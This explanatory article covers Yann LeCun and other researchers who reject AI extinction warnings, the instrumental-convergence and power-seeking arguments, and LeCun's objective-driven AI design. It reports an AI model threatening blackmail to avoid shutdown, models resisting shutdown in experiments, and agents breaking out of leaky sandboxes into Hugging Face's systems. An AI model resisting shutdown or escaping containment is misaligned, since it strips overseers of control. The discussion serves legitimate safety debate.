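# Yann LeCun and other eminent dissenters from AI extinction warnings

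## Who disagreed, and over which warnings

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern artificial intelligence (AI) possible, warned publicly that it could end humanity. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, called the idea ridiculous. Other senior figures, including Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell, also rejected the warnings, often for different reasons. By late 2026 Hinton and Bengio sounded more urgent, and LeCun had not changed his mind.

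Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. The term therefore covers outcomes in which everyone survives but people can no longer decide anything important. An extinction warning is a public statement that makes two claims, that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this deserves priority. The dissenters are senior researchers who publicly reject these warnings, but they do not all reject the same claim.

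A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Most current AI assistants and agents run on LLMs. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Human-level AI would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all of them. The dispute is mainly about human-level AI and superintelligence, neither of which was available in 2023. Even those who warn of extinction accept that ordinary chatbots don't threaten humanity's survival. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, concluded that today's deployed systems are not capable of taking control of humanity, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

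### The 2018 Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society of computer scientists, has given the Turing Award every year since 1966. It rewards contributions "of lasting and major technical importance to the computer field", as VentureBeat reported, and comes with $1 million, partly funded by Google. Journalists usually describe it as computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize.

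In March 2019 ACM (2019) named Bengio, Hinton and LeCun winners of the 2018 Turing Award, citing "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, with adjustable numbers, or weights, on the connections between them. A deep network has many layers of these units. Training a network means showing it examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Hinton helped to establish backpropagation, the procedure that works out which way to adjust each weight. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which made machines good at recognizing images. Bengio worked on representing words as lists of numbers and on "attention", a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of its input. Today's LLMs use both. ACM's announcement, reproduced in the University of Patras' *ΤΟ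 2019 ACM TURING AWARD*, credited deep learning with breakthroughs in computer vision, speech recognition, natural language processing and robotics.

The three had known one another for decades. LeCun did his postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, GeekWire noted, and all three belonged to the same Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains. When they won the prize, Hinton was a vice president at Google, LeCun was a vice president at Facebook, and Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, advised Microsoft. Hinton later also won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The press came to call them the "godfathers of AI", which made it easy to present their later disagreement as a family quarrel.

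### Four months in 2023

The first big public warning of 2023 came on 22 March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the LLM that OpenAI had released the week before. About 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). Bengio also signed, but Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not.

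In early May Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. In later interviews he agreed that an advanced AI "could figure out how to kill humans" and said it was not clear to him that anyone could solve the problem. The writer jai collected these remarks in a polemic against LeCun on the Effective Altruism Forum. Later in May Bengio published an essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which defined a rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behaviour could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humans, and perhaps endanger the species. Meanwhile, according to jai, LeCun was calling people who spoke of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers" and maintaining that those who feared advanced AI were rarely those who built it. That generalization had become awkward for him because his fellow laureates, Hinton and Bengio, were both exceptions to it.

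The warning specifically about extinction came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, along with dangers to whole societies like nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading AI laboratories. LeCun, Ng and Mitchell did not sign.

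The letter proposed a policy with a deadline, and people could back it because they feared disinformation or job losses, even if they had no view on extinction. The statement proposed no policy and gave no probability, date or mechanism, which made it easy to endorse. A person who put the risk at 1% could sign beside a person who put it at 50%. Its lack of detail also left critics with little to refute except the possibility of extinction itself, or its ranking alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

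LeCun answered at a press event in Paris on 13 June, calling the notion that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Taylor reported. He conceded that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said this would not happen for many years and that experts could be trusted to keep the machines safe. He compared the demand for a safety plan to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented turbojets. He also opposed rules that would slow research.

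It is hard to say how unusual either view was among educated outsiders that month. Taylor noted that at a Yale meeting in the same week, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, while the other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". The figures come from one invitation-only event, and the survey doesn't show whether the laureates' public disagreement, by then some weeks old, helped divide the executives.

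### The dissenters and what each denies

Andrew Ng has probably taught machine learning to more people than anyone else alive. He was a professor at Stanford, the founding leader of the Google Brain research team, a co-founder of the online-course company Coursera and, until 2017, chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In response to the May statement, he said he could not see how AI posed a meaningful risk of extinction. He thought AI was more likely to help against real threats to large parts of humanity, such as the next pandemic, and concluded that development should go faster.

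Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. As a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter, she built Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles, and she has spent much of her career studying what machines lack when they seem to understand. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* traces the field's long record of failed predictions to a poor grasp of what intelligence is. One error she describes is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Neither she nor Ng has won the Turing Award.

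Gary Marcus and Jensen Huang are often grouped with these dissenters. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticized deep learning for years as unreliable. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips on which AI companies train their models. As an executive rather than a researcher, he falls outside the definition of a dissenter given above, but his denial was the most absolute of all. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI ends humanity by 2030 at 0%, as Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* (2026) reports.

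| | Post in 2023 | Post in late 2026 | Claim denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta; professor at New York University | Chairman of AMI Labs | That machines smarter than people would escape human control |
| Andrew Ng | Head of AI Fund and DeepLearning.AI; adjunct professor at Stanford | The same | That AI has a plausible route to causing extinction |
| Melanie Mitchell | Professor at the Santa Fe Institute | The same | That human-level AI is near enough, or well enough understood, to support such forecasts |
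| Gary Marcus | Emeritus professor at New York University | The same | That present-day neural networks show superintelligence to be imminent |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | The same | That AI could wipe out humanity by 2030 |

These denials rest on different views. LeCun expects AI to reach and surpass human level, and thinks engineers will be able to control it. Mitchell doubts that anyone can foresee human-level AI from where the field now stands. If a laboratory built such a system next year, Mitchell's doubt would be settled and LeCun's confidence would face its first real test. If someone proved that no superintelligence could be kept obedient, LeCun's case would collapse, but Mitchell could still reply that such a machine is a distant speculation. Both have a low opinion of LLMs as a route to human-level AI, which is one reason reporters group them.

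Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site and not an authoritative source, lists Marcus, Mitchell and LeCun as doubting that today's neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent. As described, their doubt concerns present technology and the near future, so a person could share it and still think that a later kind of AI might be lethal. Marcus signed the pause letter of March 2023, so his scepticism did not mean he wanted to leave AI companies alone. Huang's 0% is similarly limited because it only covers the period up to 2030, and somebody who thought the danger was real but ten years off could agree with it.

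### Where the three laureates stand in late 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. The BBC programme *Newsnight* then asked Hinton whether he believed there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within about ten years. He answered that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing, but that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). He added that it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1% (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

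The presenter suggested the number and Hinton did not reject it, so his answer falls well short of a forecast. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that later that month he put the risk of "catastrophic harm" at 10–20% and called this a gut feeling. Catastrophic harm is broader than extinction, so the second range is not evidence that his estimate rose within weeks. His sense of timing has clearly changed, though. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he told *Newsnight* he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

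*AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reported that in November Hinton predicted a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, and said people might turn out to have been better off without AI. Yet NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* reported that in the same interview he rejected the label "doomer" and said "My gut is that we're still in control". When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might really wipe out humanity, he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that". He thought this could be prevented with far more effort than anyone was making.

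Bengio told AFP in September that humanity is "losing control" of AI and that the world needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms. RTL Today published the interview as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He now helps run LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called on companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems.

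Bengio said in October 2025 that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated his remarks the following spring in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Bengio's argument doesn't depend on a particular probability, so a dissenter has to do more than show that extinction is unlikely.

De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, recounts that LeCun left Meta after twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that works on AI for the physical world rather than on language. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies his best-known recent phrase, "zero concerns", to extinction. In the article, the phrase refers to a run of incidents that summer in which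 AI agents had got out of hand, though LeCun is also not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the gravest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed the people in charge, saying that the agents did what OpenAI had asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Hinton, by contrast, called the same events "a stark warning" of what agents can already do.

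On 12 October, in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover of the world science fiction and argued against slowing development, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) wrote in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. With proper safety standards, LeCun said, AI would be safer to develop than a jet aircraft, and progress would come gradually, field by field, so no all-powerful system could appear overnight. He also said that current AI only replays knowledge humanity has already gathered, though he made a passing exception for mathematics and software development.

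## Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

LeCun's oldest reason for dismissing a machine takeover is that he does not see why machines that outsmart people would want to rule them. His critics reply that a machine could seek power without wanting to rule, because power helps with almost any goal it might have.

### The argument from evolution

In a Facebook post of February 2016, LeCun made a mainly engineering argument. For a machine to take over the world, he wrote, its builders would have to make a series of stupid mistakes and care nothing about safety, as if they had built a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. They would also have to design it to be malevolent. If they did, a second AI with the same computing power that specialized in destroying the first would win. LeCun put the post between mock computer tags marking it as not really serious, but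 he later repeated the idea of a specialist AI without such tags.

In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) answered that he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent machines. He had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, where the worry was about side effects. He borrowed an explanation from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook. A system that maximizes some quantity will often push everything the quantity leaves out to extreme values. If people care about one of those things, they may lose it even if the system isn't malevolent.

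City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* reported on a question-and-answer session LeCun held on Quora the same year. He said people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance because the only intelligence they have ever met is human. He called the will to dominate "a very human one (and only for certain humans)".

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the full argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay for Scientific American. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so it supplies the means but never the goal. On this view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws and does not by itself make an animal want to rule. Animals get their goals from natural selection, which favoured an instinct to survive and, among our primate ancestors,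 a drive for social dominance. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they argued that an intelligent machine has no such instincts and will serve whatever goals people set for it.

LeCun and Zador cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live largely alone. Males of both species fight, mostly over females, which suggested to LeCun and Zador that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

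By 2023 LeCun was relying more on human examples. He told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that the most intelligent humans are mostly not the ones who want to lead. Business Insider reported that he had cited Albert Einstein as an example to the Financial Times. The Decoder covered a post in which he predicted that humans would remain the "apex species" even alongside smarter machines. In a post quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that politicians and executives already direct advisers smarter than they are, so he could not see why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

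LeCun is probably right about the advisers, but this helps his case less than it seems to. When TIME interviewed him again in January 2024, the interviewer pointed out that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun repeated that the urge has nothing to do with intelligence, and brought up orangutans, who have no use for it. "That's why humans are the dominant species, not orangutans", the interviewer said. LeCun replied that people will set the machines' goals, and that nobody would buy a machine that wanted to dominate its owner. If someone built one anyway, he said, better AIs would take it down, as police do with criminals. But even if intelligence and ambition are only weakly linked, a few ambitious people can still run everything. LeCun's argument therefore requires either that every powerful machine lack the urge to dominate or that better AIs can stop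 the ones that have it.

Orangutans are also an awkward choice because they have suffered the kind of harm Muehlhauser had in mind. People have brought them close to extinction by clearing their forests, and hardly anyone who did so wanted to dominate them.

The inference also has a gap, because even if natural selection gave humans a drive for power, machines could acquire one in another way. LLMs, for instance, learn from text written by people, which is full of ambition and the fear of death. Whether they pick up anything like these drives by imitation is an open question.

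LeCun shares a starting point with the people he argues against, the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It is the claim that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. LeCun and Zador in effect granted it when they wrote that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun takes comfort from this because a highly intelligent machine could be entirely obedient. Bostrom worries that such a machine could also pursue something worthless or lethal, and that its intelligence would not correct the goal. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so an extinction warning needs a further premise that gives reason to expect someone will build a dangerous one.

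### The coffee machine

Most people who issue the warnings base that premise on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. LeCun had to answer this claim on 26 September 2019, when he linked to the essay on Facebook and several well-known researchers began arguing in the comments. Ben Pace reproduced the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

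A commenter named Elliot Olds told LeCun that he had never addressed the point. Olds wrote that an AI whose goal was to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal.

Russell followed with a simpler case. A machine gets its only reward from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a nearby human will switch it off, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given the machine hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

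Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers. First, once the machine has delivered the coffee, its reason to protect itself disappears and people can turn it off. Second, only "unbelievably stupid" engineers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Third, competent engineers would also make it possible to add new terms later, as education and laws add them for humans. Fourth, physics limits even the cleverest machine, and something much less intelligent could destroy it, as a virus can kill a person. Fifth, a second machine designed only to neutralize the rogue one would always beat it. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligence and stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

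A safeguard term works only if its penalty exceeds what the machine expects to lose by being switched off. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of switching the machine off before it arrives. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the machine presses. If pressing carries a penalty of 0.02, it is worth only 0.98 and the machine leaves the human alone, which is LeCun's point. But if the chance of shutdown rises to 10%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.90 and the machine presses again. A penalty bigger than 1 would always keep the machine from pressing this button, but it would not stop the machine from locking the kitchen door or staying on in some other way that no engineer had thought to penalize.

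Adding terms to the machine's objective later is also difficult, because a machine that pursues only its present objective has the same reason to resist the change as to resist shutdown. Either could prevent it from getting the coffee.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was really optimal. He argued that killing people would be risky unless the robot was omnipotent, because humans would retaliate or send protector robots. An omnipotent robot, he said, would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had specified it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things researchers were trying to avoid.

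LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes. He also suggested that instrumental aims are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, and again cited the orangutan. The coffee example partly supports him. If the risk of shutdown is 1%, disabling the button raises the machine's chance of success by only 0.01, so a small opposing incentive is enough to outweigh the gain.

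Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time". Engineers normally give a system a fixed objective to optimize, and he gave the example of social media feeds that maximize clicks. He did not think anyone could work out the right objective in advance and give it to a machine. Instead, he wanted machines to be uncertain about what people value and to leave alone whatever they were unsure of.

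Bengio then tried to sum up. He thought the question was whether people could handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. He was not sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to hope so. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not, given the stakes. He also feared that a single careless or greedy person might release a dangerous AI even if everybody else knew how to build a safe one.

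Zador compared the killer coffee robot to choosing 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. The answer is valid but unnatural. He thought the robot solution appeals to humans because killing is something humans do. He was claiming that a search is unlikely to find such solutions, and his only evidence was the rarity of such behaviour in nature.

LeCun then said that societies have used laws for millennia to correct the aims of corporations and governments, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, so competent people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. When LeCun said that existential threats have to be designed as such, Russell brought up climate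 change, which nobody designed. LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable, saying that side effects appear and people correct them.

Bengio suggested that a future AI might be able to foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that equally powerful AI systems could set it, and Bengio pointed out that the learned critics already used in machine learning tend to be biased. LeCun also said that nobody yet had a good design for an autonomous machine that could devise new strategies in the real world. That was fair in 2019, but it is hard to maintain after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

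By the end, the discussion was hardly about evolution. LeCun agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. He said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective, no way to change it, and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio spoke last and said that as agents grow more powerful, they exploit loopholes more easily and the mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to correct them.

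### Counting the outcomes

Russell had picked a particular goal. Claiming that most goals lead to the same behavior requires a way to count goals. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one it is off, and if it stays on, it can reach any one of the other three. If each outcome gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous range so that ties don't matter, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best for three quarters of reward functions.

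If n outcomes require the agent to be on, the fraction is n/(n+1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes and about 99.9% for a thousand. The agent stays on because most of the outcomes that might turn out to be valuable require it to be on, not because it has a survival instinct.

Alex Turner was working on a proof along these lines when the Facebook debate took place. He and his colleagues published it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied agents that move among a finite number of states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They defined the power of a state $s$ as

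$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$R$ is a reward function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor (close to 1 for a patient agent), and $V^*_R$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. The expectation is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different goals. Suppose the rewards in the four-outcome example are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent stays permanently in the outcome it picks. The formula then gives 1/2 for being off and 3/4 for being on with the choice still open.

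The proof also does not require the rewards to be independent. Suppose somebody has deliberately made shutdown attractive, with a reward of 10 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the other outcomes. There are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers over the four outcomes. Being off gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version, which Thorstad (2026) explains in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. If one action leads to all the options that another does, or to a matching set, and possibly more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour it as favour the other. This holds for any discount rate and any initial beliefs about the rewards.

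The theorem was about agents that choose perfectly, which real systems don't do. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many kinds of decision-making procedures in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

### From possible goals to likely ones

Engineers do not choose reward functions at random. LeCun's remark about brakes already implied this objection, and the philosopher David Thorstad has developed it against the theorems themselves. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If the values he attaches to the two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime. He is still hardly any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign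 his values at random.

Thorstad also replaces the off state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see no real difference between Dreamland and being off has conceded that counting the states on each side is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

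He also separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help most people with their goals, and most people do pursue it, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Turner's theorems mainly concern the first claim. Turner and colleagues conjectured, as an extrapolation, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they did not prove it.

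Defenders of the warnings can reply that engineers choose the training signal, but not necessarily the goals a system ends up with. Thorstad describes some of their evidence. An agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that power-seeking often produces useful results, which earn rewards, so punishing it in training might only teach a system to seek power discreetly.

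Thorstad replies that these failures involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do on a long task with nobody asking it questions.

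The counting argument establishes that shutdown resistance requires no instinct, and that an agent whose goals were more or less random would probably have a reason to stay on. But n/(n+1) is close to useless as a forecast, because an agent's goals depend on its training, which the formula leaves out. Christian Tarsney reaches a similar view by another route in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds an important kernel of truth in the idea that they will, but notes that in many situations no available option clearly gives more power than the rest, so the idea can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

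### Models that kept running

Since 2025 researchers have tested whether real LLMs resist shutdown, and Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews the main results. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic described in 2025, one of its Claude models found out that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and threatened to expose his affair unless he cancelled the plan. In a study published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that carrying on would trigger a shutdown. Several of the most capable models usually found a way to keep working. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown stopped nearly all of this resistance, except in one model, which often resisted until the researchers made the instruction much stronger.

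Thorstad is unimpressed by the result because the models had been ordered to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown mattered, so some resistance was to be expected. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model that already had a poor safety record. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. The original result also came from a single study of a single task, with little at stake.

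These are fair criticisms of anyone who treats the experiments as a preview of catastrophe, but they don't save the argument from evolution. No engineer gave these models a survival instinct, yet some kept themselves running to finish a list of sums, much as Russell's coffee machine would have. The experiments give more support to LeCun's other answer, that people can simply add a safeguard, since a plain instruction was usually enough to prevent this. That is good enough for a maths test, but Russell objected in 2019 to relying on such a safeguard when a single failure could be irreversible.

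## Whether obedient machines can be engineered

LeCun doesn't think telling an LLM to behave is a reliable safeguard. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster". He wants to build a different kind of machine that would predict the results of its plans and check them against built-in safety rules before acting. He has published a design for it, so others can look for ways it could fail.

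### How the machine would choose

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper. He wrote that other people had already proposed almost all of its ideas, and that his contribution was to fit them together. He began by noting that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems remain less reliable than people after millions of practice runs. He argued that the teenager learns faster because she already has a world model, a learned ability to predict what will happen if she takes a given action. She can predict that she will skid if she takes a bend too fast, so she doesn't have to learn it by skidding.

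Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a loading bay. Its perception module uses camera images to estimate where everything is. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, such as a route. The world model predicts the state of the warehouse after each action, and a cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. The actor adjusts the route to reduce the total cost until it stops falling. The robot carries out only the first action or first few, looks again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used predictions in this way since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs because the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function.

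Engineers write the fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and no training can alter it. It covers things like damage to the robot. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an outline published four months before the paper, also includes violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour. The other part, the critic, learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost lies ahead, so the robot doesn't have to simulate the whole future. A configurator module adjusts the other modules to suit the task, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs.

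In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) distinguished a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, from a guardrail objective, made up of immutable terms that ensure safety. He calls the approach objective-driven AI. In the subtitle of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he promised systems that would be "steerable and safe", and the slides of LeCun (2026) describe the same basic arrangement. In symbols, the machine looks for the actions

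$$a^*=\arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[C(s_t)+\sum_i w_i\,G_i(s_t)\Big],\qquad s_{t+1}=\text{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the predicted state after step $t$, $C$ is the task cost, the $G_i$ are guardrail costs with weights $w_i$, and Pred is the world model. The guardrails apply to predicted states, so they can only penalize harm that the world model predicts.

An ordinary LLM does no such search, LeCun told Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal Daedalus. It produces text piece by piece. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he considers a very primitive kind of search. He also said that developers can't train an LLM for every question, so one that seemed brilliant may talk nonsense when the wording is unfamiliar. A safeguard that depends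 on the same training could fail in the same way. An objective-driven machine would instead work out the likely harm of each new plan. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that people also plan by imagining the outcome of a sequence of actions.

### The person behind the crate

Suppose the robot has two routes to the loading bay. Plan A cuts through a packing area and has a task cost of 2, while plan B goes around it and has a task cost of 5. The world model predicts no harm on either route, so both have a guardrail cost of 0 and the robot takes A. But somebody is kneeling behind a crate in the packing area, and the world model doesn't include her. Plan A's true guardrail cost is 10, for a total of 12, so the robot should have taken B, even though its guardrail and search both worked as the engineers intended.

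LeCun's design has some protection against this. Because the robot replans after every few actions, it can turn back if the woman comes into view in time. A world model that represents its own uncertainty would help too. If it puts the chance that someone is there at $p$, plan A's expected total is $2+10p$, and the robot takes B whenever $p$ is above 30%. That threshold is far too high when a person could be run over, but engineers can lower it to 0.3% by raising the guardrail cost to 1,000. Raising the cost doesn't help if the model is certain that nobody is there. LeCun regards representing several possible futures as one of the essential problems in building the system.

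Searching for the best-scoring plan makes such mistakes more likely, because a planner that compares more routes has more chances to find one that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. Suppose 100 possible routes through the packing area would all hit the woman, and the world model has an independent 1% chance of failing to predict the collision on each. The chance that at least one route looks safe is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If that route also scores better than B, the robot will take it. Real errors are rarely independent, so the 63% only illustrates the problem.

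LeCun's way of training world models adds another difficulty. He thinks predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, so he wants the models to learn an abstract representation that leaves out whatever they can't predict, as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore the individual molecules. The training has to balance this against keeping as much information as possible. But LeCun told Manyika that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. A model might therefore poorly represent a person wandering around a warehouse, and a guardrail can't respond to details that the representation has dropped.

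Curiosity could add to the danger. When Manyika raised the subject, LeCun said that a machine unsure what an action will do should try it, observe the result and correct its model. He compared this to babies who throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall. But when a mistake could kill someone, a safe machine should avoid actions whose results it can't predict. Engineers would have to decide when caution should override curiosity.

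### Fixed rules and adjustable parts

The guardrails in LeCun's slides never change, but the 2022 design has several adjustable parts that could weaken them.

In the paper, each intrinsic cost has a weight, which the configurator changes so that the machine can concentrate on different subgoals. Suppose the robot does see the woman and correctly predicts a guardrail cost of 10, but the configurator has reduced the guardrail's weight to 0.2 because the delivery is urgent. Plan A now costs $2+0.2\times10=4$, which is less than B's 5, so the robot knowingly runs into her. Engineers could fix the guardrails' weights or forbid any plan that carries a risk. But if they forbade all risk, a robot that sees a tiny risk on every route would never move, so someone has to choose an acceptable level. LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, because he hadn't specified how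 it would identify subgoals and set up the machine to pursue them.

The sum in the formula also stops at step $T$, because no machine can simulate the future forever. LeCun relies on the critic to estimate later costs. The critic learns by comparing past states in its memory with the intrinsic costs that followed. This should work well for frequent harms, such as a robot scraping against shelves, but it is harder to see how the critic would learn to anticipate a harm that has never happened, such as an irreversible loss of human control.

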